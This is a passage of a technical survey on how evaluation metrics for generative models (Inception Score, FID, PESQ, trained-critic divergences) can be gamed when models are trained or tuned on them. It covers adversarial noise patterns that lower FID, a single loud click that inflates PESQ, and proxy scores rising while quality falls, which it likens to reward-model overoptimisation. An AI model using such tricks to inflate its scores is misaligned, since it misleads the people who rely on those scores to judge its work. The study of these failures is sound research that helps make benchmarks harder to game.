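where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The score is high when Inception classifies each image confidently and the images together cover many classes. It runs from 1 to 1,000, and real images play no part in it. A variant called the Mode Score was meant to take account of the classes in the training data, but *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) shows that the two scores are equivalent. The terms that refer to the training data cancel out.

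Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, showed how far the score could depart from image quality. They started with random noise and changed the pixels in 100 small steps, each in the direction that raised Inception's probability for a chosen class. They did this for each of the 1,000 classes. The resulting images scored 986.10, while real ImageNet photographs scored between 63 and 66, depending on the version of the network. When they started from a GAN's images instead of noise, the results scored about 900 but looked no more natural than the originals.

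The same weakness can lower a good image's score. *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (2022) reports noise images with Inception Scores over 135 and realistic-looking images with scores below 3. FID is vulnerable too. Changes too small for people to notice raised the FID between ImageNet photographs and their altered copies to about 7,900.

These attacks are deliberate, and Gulrajani and colleagues say that training directly on the Inception Score is arguably off limits for a benchmark. A developer can also exploit the score by accident. Barratt and Sharma warned that researchers were using it to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep, which also favors models that the score overrates.

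Gulrajani and colleagues gave AC-GAN as a possible case of a generator trained on the measure that scores it. An AC-GAN is a GAN whose discriminator also classifies images, and its generator is trained to produce images that the classifier assigns to the intended class. *Conditional Image Synthesis With Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (2016) reports an Inception Score of 8.25 on CIFAR-10, against a previous best of 8.09. The researchers tried 27 configurations, chose the one with the best Inception Score, and computed the published score on new images from that model. Using new images reduces the risk that the result reflects a lucky sample, but it does not correct for flaws in the Inception Score itself.

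According to Gulrajani and colleagues, Shu and colleagues suggested in 2017 that the gain came from a bias in where AC-GAN's images fall relative to the boundaries between classes, and that this bias happens to raise the Inception Score. This explanation remains a suspicion, and the gain was only 0.16 points, with a margin of 0.07 on each score.

### Lowering FID by choosing different images

FID compares generated images with real ones, but Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that much of the comparison depends on ImageNet classes. They studied FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, and mapped which parts of a generated image most affected FID. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, and the most influential regions were usually outside the face, in areas that Inception associated with classes such as "seat belt" or "bow tie".

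They then tested how much FID could fall without changing the generator. They generated 250,000 faces with StyleGAN2, gave each image a weight, and adjusted the weights to minimise FID. They then drew 50,000 of the images, using the weights as probabilities. To check whether the selected set was really better, they computed the Fréchet distance with three other networks.

| Network that supplies the features | Random selection | Selection by FID | Change |
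|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (trained on ImageNet classes) | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66.4% |
| ResNet-50 (trained on ImageNet classes) | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37.0% |
| SwAV (trained without class labels) | 1.42 | 1.24 | −12.7% |
| CLIP (trained to match images with captions) | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4.3% |

The images showed no clear improvement, even though FID fell by 66%, which would normally count as a major breakthrough. Images with the highest and lowest weights contained visible faults about equally often. More than half of the false improvement also appeared when measured with ResNet-50, which has a different architecture from Inception, because both networks learned the same classes. As with learned translation metrics, switching to another network is a weak check if the two had similar training.

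Kynkäänniemi and colleagues argue that the small change in the CLIP distance doesn't just reflect insensitivity in CLIP, because the distance fell by about 40% in another comparison where the images did look better.

### Discriminators built on ImageNet networks

A developer can exploit the same weakness without computing FID. Projected GANs have a discriminator that works on features from a network already trained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues trained one with FastGAN, a small generator, and compared it with StyleGAN2 at a point where the two had similar FID and variety on faces. The Projected GAN's faces were visibly more distorted, and its CLIP distance was significantly higher. They concluded that the generator had received information about ImageNet classes through the discriminator, and so reproduced the aspects of the data related to those classes more closely than others.

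*Projected GANs Converge Faster* (2021) reports human ratings of image realism. On human faces from FFHQ, people favoured the Projected GAN 5% of the time, StyleGAN2-ADA 32%, and real photographs 61%. Over all ten datasets, however, they favoured the Projected GAN 25% of the time and StyleGAN2-ADA 15%. On animal faces, which ImageNet covers well, the Projected GAN led StyleGAN2-ADA by 55% to 4%.

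A standard FastGAN received only 2% for human faces, so the pretrained discriminator probably did not cause the poor faces. More likely, the generator was weak and FID did not reflect the extent of the problem. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID reliable for tracking a single training run or comparing minor changes in settings. They advise caution when comparing two models that differ substantially in architecture or training, because one may reproduce ImageNet classes better for reasons unrelated to quality.

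### Turning FID into a training loss

All the quantities in the FID formula have gradients, so in principle a developer can train on FID directly. But a reliable FID takes about 50,000 generated images, and a training step typically uses between 64 and 1,024. With 1,024 images, the estimated covariance matrix has no variation in at least half of its 2,048 directions. Generating 50,000 images at every step and computing gradients through all of them would take far too much memory and time.

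Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, solved this problem by using many images to estimate the distance but only the newest ones to compute the gradient. Their method, FD-loss, continues the training of an existing generator:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the real images' features once, and keep them fixed.
2. Generate 50,000 images with the existing generator to get starting values for its own mean and covariance.
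3. Generate a batch of 1,024 new images and extract their features.
4. Combine these features with stored information about earlier images, and compute the Fréchet distance to the real images.
5. Change the generator's parameters to reduce the distance, treating the stored information as constant, then return to step 3.

Yang and colleagues tried two ways of storing the information. A queue keeps the features of recent images, adding each new batch and dropping the oldest. The alternative is a running average. If m is the average feature vector and S is the average of each feature vector multiplied by its own transpose, the updates are

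m ← βm + (1 − β)m_batch,

S ← βS + (1 − β)S_batch,

and the covariance is S − mmᵀ. At the setting they preferred, β = 0.999, each new batch gets a weight of 0.1%. This method does not need to store any individual features.

They tested both the queue and the running average on pMF-B, a 118-million-parameter generator that produces an ImageNet picture in a single pass. Its FID started at 3.31. Training on batches of 1,024 without stored information worsened it to 3.84, while a queue of 50,000 features lowered it to 0.89 and the running average lowered it to 0.81. A queue of 500,000 reached only 1.22 because many of its features came from much older versions of the generator.

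Real ImageNet photographs held back from training have an FID of 1.68. By this measure, the trained generator's pictures were closer to the training photographs than these real photographs were.

### Training on one network and scoring with others

Yang and colleagues repeated the training with other networks, which they call encoders, in place of Inception. Distances from different encoders have very different scales, so they divided each one by the distance for real photographs:

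FDr = FD(generated images, training photographs) / FD(validation photographs, training photographs).

Validation photographs are real ones that the generator did not train on, and their ratio is 1 by definition. FDr6 is the average of this ratio over six encoders: Inception, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP. The table gives the results for pMF-B, and lower is better throughout. None of these models trained on CLIP.

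| Encoder used in training | Inception ratio | ConvNeXt ratio | DINOv2 ratio | MAE ratio | SigLIP ratio | CLIP ratio | FDr6 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 | 3.31 |
| Inception | 0.48 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 | 0.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.98 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 8.46 | 1.64 |
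| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 | 4.89 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.63 | 6.42 |
| SigLIP | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 | 7.71 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.56 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 | 0.94 |

Among the models trained on a single encoder, each had the best ratio on its own encoder. Training on Inception cut the Inception ratio by 76% but the CLIP ratio by only 10%. Some of the improvement was probably real, since all six ratios fell, but FID greatly overstated it.

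Training on SigLIP cut the CLIP ratio by 53% but more than doubled FID, from 3.31 to 7.71, so the model would have looked like a failure on FID alone. SigLIP and CLIP may share errors because both learned to match images with text. That can't explain the whole result, because training on SigLIP also lowered the DINOv2 ratio by 58% and the MAE ratio by 34%, and neither of those encoders learned from text. When Yang and colleagues inspected the images themselves, their judgments matched the newer encoders' results. The Inception-trained model did not produce the best pictures, and models trained on newer encoders produced objects with better structure.

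The results for Inception were less favourable with JiT, a family of generators that normally build up a picture over 50 steps. FD-loss turned them into one-step generators. Training the smallest, JiT-B, on Inception cut its FID from 3.71 to 0.76 but raised its FDr6 from 15.65 to 22.48. This is a hard comparison for FD-loss because it sets one step against 50. The larger JiT-L, run for one step without further training, had an FID of 292 and an FDr6 of 215, so training on Inception clearly and greatly improved its one-step results. Even so, its FDr6 after training was 12.86, worse than the 50-step original's 10.73.

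### FDr6 as a partly trained-on metric

Yang and colleagues trained their best models on three encoders together, SigLIP, Inception and MAE. These encoders supply half of FDr6, so these models too were trained partly on the measure used to score them. *AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports FD-r3, the average over the other three encoders. The next table splits FDr6 into its two halves for the largest pMF and JiT generators and two strong rivals, REPA-E and RAE-XL.

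| Model | FDr6 | Average for SigLIP, Inception and MAE | Average for ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP (FD-r3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-H, original | 6.87 | 7.65 | 6.09 |
| pMF-H with FD-loss | 1.89 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| JiT-H with FD-loss | 2.65 | 0.85 | 4.44 |
| REPA-E | 3.04 | 2.75 | 3.33 |
| RAE-XL | 3.26 | 2.59 | 3.92 |

FD-loss improved pMF-H by 86% on the encoders used in training and by 56% on the others. The improved model has the best score in the table on both FDr3 and FDr6. JiT-H beats both rivals on FDr6 but loses to both on the encoders not used in its training, so its second place depends on the encoders it was trained on.

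Even FD-r3 may favor some of these models. Yang and colleagues list REPA-E and RAE-XL among models that use semantic distillation, so they learned partly from a pretrained encoder's features. If that encoder resembles one in FD-r3, these two models also have an advantage on the metric. JiT-H also trails on CLIP alone, at 10.37 against 6.28 for REPA-E and 7.87 for RAE-XL.

### Comparisons by people

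Yang and colleagues ran a human study to check that they had not just found a broader metric to exploit. Seventeen people cast 2,929 valid votes. For each vote, they compared two grids of nine pictures from the same ImageNet class and chose the grid with the higher visual fidelity or declared a tie. The grids appeared in random order, and voters could not see which model had made each one. When a trained model was compared with its original version, both started from the same random numbers, so the pictures were directly comparable.

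In all three families of generator, voters preferred pictures from the models trained to optimise a metric over pictures from the original models. The trained models had used SigLIP, Inception and MAE together, so the votes do not show whether training on Inception alone would have had the same effect.

In a second set of comparisons, voters preferred real photographs to every generator, including the strongest, pMF-H. FID, however, rated pMF-H better than the photographs, with scores of 0.77 and 1.68 respectively (lower is better). FDr6 ranked the photographs first, as the voters did. Voters judged only fidelity, so the study could not have detected a generator that produced excellent pictures with too little variety.

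### Synthetic scans as training data

Medical imaging offers a test closer to a real final task. In *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss*, Marshall, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned their generators with FD-loss, using a queue of 5,000 images. They used the resulting synthetic scans to help train networks that outline tumours, then tested those networks on real scans. For each configuration, they averaged the predictions of five networks. The table gives the Dice score, which is 100 when the predicted tumour matches the true one exactly and 0 when they do not overlap.

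| Encoder used in FD-loss | Liver tumours (LiTS) | Liver tumours (MCT) | Brain tumours, enhancing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 60.9 | 65.0 |
| Inception | 44.5 | 55.8 | 65.3 |
| RadInception (trained on medical scans) | 47.2 | 52.4 | 63.3 |
| BiomedCLIP (trained on biomedical images and text) | 47.7 | 62.9 | 66.9 |
| MedDINOv3 (trained on abdominal CT) | 52.3 | 64.5 | not tested |

Training on Inception features made the synthetic scans less useful for both liver datasets, while using MedDINOv3 features instead raised the scores by 5.4 and 3.6 points. Pretraining an encoder on medical images was not enough by itself, since RadInception lowered the score by 8.5 points on the second dataset. The generator copies whichever properties the encoder represents, which may not include the edges and textures that matter for finding a tumour.

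These scores come from a task on real scans, so the gains cannot be an artefact of the Fréchet distance. They may still be slightly too high, because Marshall and colleagues chose the best encoder for each dataset using the same test results they reported. For brain tumours, ordinary methods such as rotating and stretching the real scans scored 68.2, better than any of the synthetic data.

### Fréchet hacking

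Gao, Zhou and colleagues use the term Fréchet hacking for training that keeps lowering the target distance while the pictures stop improving or get worse. Both of their examples involve Inception.

In the first, they left pMF-B unchanged and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its pictures, solely to lower FID. The pattern was clearly visible as fine, grainy interference, yet FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56. Adding the noise lowered FID more than moving to pMF-L, the next larger model in the same family, which has more than three times as many parameters and an FID of 2.72.

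The second example comes from ordinary training, in which Gao, Zhou and colleagues trained JiT-B on Inception features with FD-loss. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the Inception ratio improved, falling by 29.4%, while the CLIP ratio worsened, rising by 8.5%. This resembles the curves for reward models, in which the proxy kept improving after the gold reward had begun to fall. CLIP takes the place of the gold reward here, but it has blind spots too, so the 8.5% rise does not measure lost quality.

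Using more encoders reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the set is still fixed and a generator can learn to produce faults that none of them detects. Gao, Zhou and colleagues also found visible faults in pictures from a JiT-L generator trained with FD-loss. Their remedy, AdvFD, adds an encoder that keeps learning during training.

Yang and colleagues had already produced a more extreme case on purpose by training pMF-B to improve its Inception-based scores at 100 times the usual learning rate. The Inception Score reached 660 and FID improved to 2.09, but the pictures had unnatural colours and obvious faults, and FDr6 worsened from 13.70 to 50.66. Their early experiments had repeatedly produced models with exceptional FID and Inception Scores but poor pictures, so they began measuring with several encoders.

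### What the Fréchet distance responds to

Lee and Kim developed a way to find out which differences between real and generated images make up a Fréchet distance. The distance is the average squared length of the moves in the cheapest rearrangement of one set of features into the other, with each set treated as a normal distribution. If T(x) is the place to which the rearrangement moves a point x, the part of the distance that lies along a direction w of length 1 is

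FD(w) = average of (wᵀ(x − T(x)))².

The parts for a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the whole distance.

Lee and Kim applied this to pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from captions in COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. One direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24% of the FID. They used CLIP to identify what it represented, and the best match was simplicity of composition. The generated pictures tended to show a single clear subject, whereas COCO photographs are often cluttered.

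This helps explain why FID gets worse when Stable Diffusion takes more steps to generate each picture, even though ImageReward, a learned metric of image quality, goes up. About two-thirds of the increase in FID came from the same direction, because the extra steps made the compositions even simpler. A developer who chose the number of steps by FID would pick a setting with a lower ImageReward score. Training a generator on this FID would presumably reward clutter, which helps if the goal is to imitate COCO but not if users want clean pictures.

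The video metric FVD has a comparable gap. It is the Fréchet distance computed on features from I3D, a network trained to recognise actions. Lee and Kim describe a 2024 experiment in which Ge and colleagues distorted real videos, applying either the same distortion to every frame or a different one of equal strength to each. Varying the distortion makes a video flicker, but FVD was barely worse for the flickering videos. Features from another network, VideoMAE-v2, were more sensitive to the flicker. Training a video generator on I3D features would therefore do little to prevent it.

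### A speech metric that rewards bad sound

Speech researchers have tested this kind of exploitation with listeners. Speech enhancement is the task of producing clean speech from a noisy recording. The usual metric is PESQ, which compares the output with a clean recording and predicts how listeners would rate it. It matches the loudness of the two recordings, converts them into a form based on human hearing, and adds up the remaining differences. PESQ began as a telephone-industry standard in 2001. The standards body has since withdrawn it in favour of the newer POLQA, but researchers still rely on PESQ.

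de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, trained the same network with different losses. One version minimised the squared difference between its output and the clean recording. Another, which they named the PESQetarian, maximised a close approximation to PESQ that has usable gradients. The table gives the scores on a standard test set. Higher is better except for word errors, which come from an automatic transcriber.

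| Recording | PESQ | POLQA | Signal-to-distortion ratio | Intelligibility (ESTOI) | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed noisy speech | 1.97 | 3.11 | 8.4 dB | 0.79 | 8.3% |
| Trained on squared difference | 2.78 | 3.87 | 18.8 dB | 0.87 | 7.6% |
| PESQetarian | 3.82 | 1.46 | −19.8 dB | 0.84 | 8.5% |

The PESQetarian's PESQ score of 3.82 would have been state of the art. Ten audio experts then rated ten samples from 0 to 100, without knowing which system had produced each version. They rated the PESQetarian lowest of all, below the noisy speech it was supposed to improve, and the version trained on squared difference highest of the models. The PESQetarian had added high-pitched artefacts that barely lowered its PESQ score.

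POLQA, PESQ's direct successor, did not share PESQ's error in this case and detected the damage. However, it could process only 56% of the files because it requires a minimum length of speech. The intelligibility score was better for the PESQetarian than for the unprocessed speech. The words remained about as recognisable as before while the sound became unpleasant, so a developer who checked PESQ only against the intelligibility score would have missed the problem.

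To look for other weaknesses, de Oliveira and colleagues trained a third version to raise PESQ while making the signal as distorted as possible. It learned to put a very loud click at the start of each recording. Adding a click alone, by replacing the first number in each noisy sound file with 666, raised PESQ from 1.97 to 3.46, a score that would have placed fourth on a public leaderboard in June 2024.

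The trick works because of how PESQ matches loudness. PESQ calculates a recording's power by summing the squares of its values, so one enormous value makes the whole recording seem loud. It then gets the speech level wrong and greatly underestimates the noise. The click goes unpenalised because a later step multiplies the first value by zero. When de Oliveira and colleagues replaced the sum of squares with a calculation that ignores extreme values, the click stopped working, and the revised metric still correlated closely with PESQ on ordinary recordings (0.973). The change did not fix every weakness, since the PESQetarian had not relied on clicks.

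This kind of exploitation does not require a neural network. In another experiment, de Oliveira and colleagues directly adjusted the sound values of six recordings, keeping the beginning and end fixed to rule out the click. The average PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76, while every other quality measure got worse. For some recordings, the official PESQ score eventually began to fall while the score on the approximation used for training kept improving, because the procedure was by then exploiting small differences between the two.

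The PESQetarian was trained on PESQ alone, just as the worst summarisation model was trained on ROUGE alone, so its failure does not rule out PESQ as one part of a broader loss. De Oliveira and colleagues add that the loopholes a network learns to exploit depend on the loss weighting and the random starting parameters, and that another training run might not lead to the same ones.

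## Whether a freshly trained critic favours adversarially trained models

A generator can exploit the fixed flaws of a frozen network such as Inception. A neural network divergence avoids this weakness because the evaluator trains a new critic for each model. But GANs are trained against a similar critic, so the metric may favour them over models trained in other ways.

### How a critic trains a model and how it scores one

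GAN training alternates between updating the discriminator and the generator. In the Wasserstein version (WGAN), the discriminator is a critic that can output any real number, and the generator learns to shrink the gap between the critic's average outputs on real and generated images. The critic typically gets about five updates for each generator update.

A neural network divergence uses the same kind of contest to score a finished model:

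D(p, q) = max over f in F of [average of Δ(f(x), f(y))],

where x is a real example, y is a generated one, F is the set of functions that the critic's architecture can represent, and Δ measures how well f separates the two. If Δ is f(x) − f(y) and F contains only functions that change slowly enough, the result approximates the earth-mover distance.

Gulrajani and colleagues built an example called the CNN divergence for images of 32 × 32 pixels:

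1. Freeze the generator, and set aside real test images that it did not train on.
2. Create a critic with random parameters and three convolutional layers.
3. Train it for 100,000 steps to separate generated images from the test images, using batches of 256.
4. Report how well the trained critic separates the two. Lower scores are better.

Scoring one GAN 50 times gave a mean of 5.51 and a standard deviation of 0.03, so randomness in the critic's training hardly affects the score.

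Im and colleagues instead trained the critic on the generator's training images and measured the separation on test images, so the critic could not improve the result by memorising the test set.

### The objection

The argument for bias is that a neural network divergence scores samples with a critic, and GANs are trained to produce samples that a critic cannot distinguish from real ones. The divergence would therefore give GANs better scores than the quality of their samples warrants.

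However, a GAN's generator learns to fool only the critics used in its training. The evaluator's critic is new, so the generator cannot have learned to exploit its particular mistakes. The conclusion follows only if the two critics also miss the same faults, which they will if their architectures limit them in the same way.

Suppose the real data are numbers with a normal distribution, mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the critic can only compute f(x) = wx, with w between −1 and 1. The largest gap it can find between real and generated data is the difference between their means. A generator trained against this critic could output 0 every time and get a perfect score of 0. A far better model, with the correct standard deviation but a mean of 0.1, would score 0.1. A newly trained critic of the same kind would give both models the same scores as before. A critic that could also compute |x|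 would give the constant generator a score of 0.80 and leave the better model at 0.1.

A freshly trained critic could also favour GANs even if they have no hidden fault. Every imperfect model fails to capture some properties of the data, and a GAN misses those that least affect a critic's score. Those properties may or may not matter for the final task.

### GANs scored on each other's criteria

Im and colleagues tested a narrow form of the objection. They trained three types of GAN with similar architectures, using the original GAN criterion, the Wasserstein criterion and a least-squares criterion respectively. They then trained new critics on the same criteria to score all three. They repeated each experiment ten times with different random seeds. The table gives the average scores from two of the critics on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and LSUN (bedrooms). Lower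 scores are better.

| GAN's training criterion | Wasserstein critic: MNIST | CIFAR-10 | LSUN | Least-squares critic: MNIST | CIFAR-10 | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.01 | 8.84 | 3.79 | −0.12 | −0.041 | −0.146 |
| Wasserstein | 7.71 | 9.88 | 2.92 | −0.05 | −0.042 | −0.206 |
| Least squares | 4.50 | 7.10 | 3.37 | −0.13 | −0.054 | −0.173 |

The Wasserstein GAN came last on its own criterion for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The least-squares GAN scored best on those datasets under both the least-squares and Wasserstein critics, while the Wasserstein GAN scored best on LSUN under both. The least-squares GAN also beat the original GAN on the original GAN criterion, which the researchers used only on MNIST because its critics were unstable. The Inception Score and FID, where available, gave the same winners. Only the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs no trained critic, gave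 different results, ranking the Wasserstein GAN first on all three datasets.

A second comparison used ready-made GANs. One of them was trained on the same criterion as the Wasserstein critic, the Wasserstein criterion with a gradient penalty. It scored worst of five on MNIST and fourth of six on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

These results are good evidence that a critic does not strongly favour GANs trained on its own formula. The evidence is weaker for the Wasserstein critic than for the least-squares one, because the differences in its scores between the three GAN types were not statistically significant. The Wasserstein critic was also unreliable with little data, as critics trained on 300 and on 90,000 validation images agreed only 55% of the time, compared with 88% for least-squares critics.

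The test could not detect a general bias towards GANs. All the models had learned from a critic, so such a bias would have improved all their scores and left the ranking unchanged.

The human ratings have the same limitation, since GANs had produced all the images. Volunteers chose the more realistic of two sets of 100 generated images. The Wasserstein critic matched their choice on 128 of 131 pairs, the least-squares critic on 122, the Inception Score on 113 and MMD on 109. There were also very few volunteers (the paper gives three in one place and five in another).

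### A comparison across model families

Gulrajani and colleagues used the CNN divergence to compare a GAN with two models trained by maximum likelihood or an approximation to it. One, PixelCNN++, generates an image one pixel at a time. The other, a variational autoencoder (VAE), learns to compress images into a short code and reconstruct them from it. They trained all three models on CIFAR-10.

| Model | CNN divergence (lower is better) |
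|---|---|
| GAN (WGAN-GP) | 12.97 |
| Memorised training set | 14.62 |
| PixelCNN++ | 16.17 |
| VAE | 18.11 |

The GAN won easily, but it was a WGAN-GP (a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty), and the evaluation critic used the same loss. The critic's architecture was also close to that of the GAN's discriminator. Gulrajani and colleagues present the result in one passage as an observed preference for models with a similar objective, but in another they say only that the similarity may explain it.

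The GAN might have ranked first because the critic favoured it or because it was the better model, and the scores alone cannot show which. GANs were known for sharp, realistic images at the time, so an unbiased measure of realism might also have ranked this one first.

The selection procedure also helped the GAN. The researchers trained 64 GANs with randomly chosen settings and reported the best score, but trained only ten versions of each of the other two models. They chose the GAN's settings by the same metric they reported, which is itself a form of metric interference. If scores were normally distributed across versions, the best of 64 would be about 2.3 standard deviations better than average, and the best of ten only about 1.5. The paper does not give the spread of the scores, so we can't tell how much of the GAN's 3.2-point lead over PixelCNN++ came from the extra attempts.

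Testing the critic for bias would require a measure of quality unlike either training objective, such as human ratings of realism and variety. Researchers could take GANs and likelihood-trained models that had been tuned equally and that people rated equally, and check whether the critic gave the GANs better scores. They could then repeat the scoring with critics increasingly unlike the GANs' discriminators. If the GANs' advantage shrank, the likely cause would be blind spots that the original critic shared with the discriminators.

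### One network trained in two ways

Comparing a GAN with PixelCNN++ changes the architecture as well as the objective. Real NVP, a network introduced in *Density estimation using Real NVP* (2016), lets researchers change the objective alone. It turns random noise z into an image x through a series of reversible steps. Running it backwards recovers the noise behind any image, which gives the image's exact log-probability density:

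log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|.

The last term corrects for stretching. If the network doubled a single number, for example, the outputs would spread over twice the space and their density would halve. A developer can therefore train the same network by maximum likelihood or against a critic, and calculate its likelihood either way.

*Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* did this with small photographs of faces. The critic-trained network produced more coherent faces, but its likelihood was worse than if it had treated every possible image as equally probable. In Gulrajani and colleagues' summary, each version scores better on the metric it was trained with and worse on the other.

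The likelihood was poor because the critic-trained network put nearly all its probability on a very thin region of the space of possible images, and the real faces lay outside that region. Pixels in the network's images were much more strongly correlated than in real photographs, and the researchers suggest that only a more powerful critic might recognise these correlations. Critic-based training left this fault in place, and a new critic of similar design would probably miss it too. The fault makes the model useless for compression but may not matter to someone who only looks at the pictures.

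Scores from an independent critic that played no part in training also suggest that a generator's quality depends on the critic it learned from. The independent critic correctly ranked the likelihood-trained networks by depth, with the deepest best, but it gave shallow and deep networks about the same score if both were trained against the same kind of critic.

In *Flow-GAN*, Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017) trained Real NVP on CIFAR-10 and measured sample quality with the Inception Score instead of a critic. They also trained on both objectives together. Bits per dimension measure how poorly a model predicts real images, and a model that treats all images as equally likely scores 8.

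| Training objective | Bits per dimension (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 3.54 | 2.92 |
| Wasserstein critic | 8.53 | 5.76 |
| Both | 4.21 | 3.90 |

The critic-trained network's samples had nearly twice the Inception Score, a metric that involves no critic, so its advantage probably includes a real gain in appearance. However, the Inception Score is weak evidence of this. Grover and colleagues also found that a model that simply adds the right amount of noise to stored training images could beat the GAN on both likelihood and Inception Score.

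Likelihood cannot settle the question either, because it is strongly biased against GANs. Gulrajani and colleagues point out that an ordinary GAN generator gets a log-likelihood of negative infinity, the worst possible, even when its images are realistic. This is because the generator turns a short list of random numbers into a much longer list of pixel values, so its images occupy zero volume in the space of possible images.

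### Why a new critic is harder to exploit

Adding the same noise pattern to every generated image can lower FID, but a new critic could learn to use the pattern to identify generated images, which would worsen the model's score under that critic. Gulrajani and colleagues knew of no model that had exploited a neural network divergence the way others had exploited the Inception Score, though they called for more research.

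The evaluator's critic can also find faults that the GAN's discriminator had the capacity to detect but never learned to. The critic trains for 100,000 steps on a fixed generator, whereas the discriminator has to keep up with a generator that changes during training.

Retraining a critic does not help it detect faults that its architecture cannot capture, as the example with f(x) = wx showed. A new critic therefore protects against models that exploit one network's accidental errors, but not against a bias built into the architecture. A more capable critic can reduce that bias, and results from particle physics show how much difference this can make.

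### Classifier scores in the CaloChallenge

Physicists use the program GEANT4 to simulate the particle showers that form inside a calorimeter, a detector that measures energy. The simulations are slow, so researchers train generative models to imitate them. *CaloChallenge 2022* (Krause, Faucci Giannelli and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 submissions, including GANs, VAEs, diffusion models and normalizing flows (reversible networks like Real NVP).

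For each submission, they trained new classifiers to separate its showers from GEANT4's. The score was the AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a random GEANT4 shower as more likely to come from GEANT4 than a random generated one. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two perfectly.

On the second dataset, whose showers consist of 6,480 energy values, the classifier could most easily tell the GANs' and VAEs' showers from real data. Diffusion models and a closely related method called conditional flow matching had the best AUCs, followed by normalizing flows. The results for pions, a type of particle, were similar, although one VAE did well when the classifier used the raw energy values.

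If learning from a critic gave models a large advantage with any new critic, the GANs should have ranked higher. But the GANs differed from the other models in much more than their objective, so this is not a controlled test. One of them had about a tenth as many parameters as the next-smallest submission on the second dataset, and GANs were among the fastest models. The GANs may have been worse models whose scores were still slightly inflated by learning from a critic.

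The challenge did have the independent measures that the CIFAR-10 comparison lacked. Krause and colleagues compared histograms of physical quantities, such as the energy in each layer and the width of the shower, which are close to what physicists need. They also calculated two distances between sets of showers without training a classifier. These distances largely agreed with the classifiers, with diffusion-type models at the top and GANs and VAEs at the bottom. Any bias the classifiers had towards GANs was therefore too small to hide a clear difference in quality.

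The choice of classifier had a large effect on the AUCs. *Denoising diffusion models with geometry adaptation for high fidelity calorimeter simulation* (2023) reports AUCs below 0.7 for its model, CaloDiffusion, on all four challenge datasets, using classifiers with two fully connected hidden layers. When Krause and colleagues added a stronger convolutional classifier for the second dataset, the AUCs of many submissions rose close to 1. CaloDREAM had led under the simpler classifier but tied with CaloDiffusion under the stronger one. The simpler classifier had missed many differences between the generated and reference data, and a generator trained against a similar classifier could have kept them.

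A more capable critic can also detect differences that do not matter. On the pion data, classifiers could separate two sets of real simulations better than chance, because slightly different versions of the software had produced them. The physicists had judged those differences irrelevant to their work.

### Why a critic penalises memorisation

Gulrajani and colleagues used a trained critic mainly because other image metrics reward copying. To show this, they compared a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 with the stored training set.

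| Metric | GAN | Memorised training set |
|---|---|---|
| Inception Score (higher is better) | 6.49 | 11.3 |
| FID on test images (lower is better) | 38.6 | 5.63 |
| CNN divergence on test images (lower is better) | 12.9 | 14.7 |

The reason is the number of samples each metric needs. If a metric can be estimated accurately from m samples of any model, it must give nearly the same score to a good model and to a stored list of m² of that model's outputs. An evaluator who draws m outputs from the list at random has about a 61% chance of getting no repeats, and the draw then looks just like a sample from the original model. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, so any metric that needs only about 224 samples (the square root of 50,000) must give a near-perfect score to a model that has memorised it.

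The CNN divergence uses about 25 million generated samples. If they all come from 50,000 stored images, each image appears about 500 times during the critic's training. The critic can learn to recognise individual images as generated, which makes the two sets easier to separate and worsens the score. It can't do this when a model keeps producing new images.

To compare metrics, the researchers counted how many memorised training images were enough to beat a well-trained GAN on small ImageNet pictures. The count was 32 under the Inception Score, 1,024 under FID, 32,768 under a CNN divergence with a quarter as many channels per layer, and more than a million under the full CNN divergence. A larger critic can memorise more images, so the evaluator can adjust the metric's sensitivity to copying by changing the critic's size.

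This sensitivity does not remove the possible bias towards GANs. On CIFAR-10, the CNN divergence gave PixelCNN++ a worse score than copying the training images, so it penalised some property of PixelCNN++'s images more than a complete lack of new images. A user who needs variety more than sharpness might rank the two differently.

### What it costs to train a new critic

Producing 25 million images is feasible for a GAN, which generates each one in a single pass. It takes much longer with PixelCNN++, which generates images pixel by pixel, or with a diffusion model, which usually needs many steps per image. The evaluator also has to train a new critic for every model, and for every checkpoint when tracking a training run.

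Real data are harder to obtain, and the critic can memorise a test set of 10,000 images, which makes every model's score worse than it should be. Gulrajani and colleagues checked whether this changes rankings by scoring 64 GANs with both 10,000 and 1.29 million test images. The two sets of scores were strongly correlated. But the check included only GANs, so it does not show that a small test set is safe for comparing different families of models.

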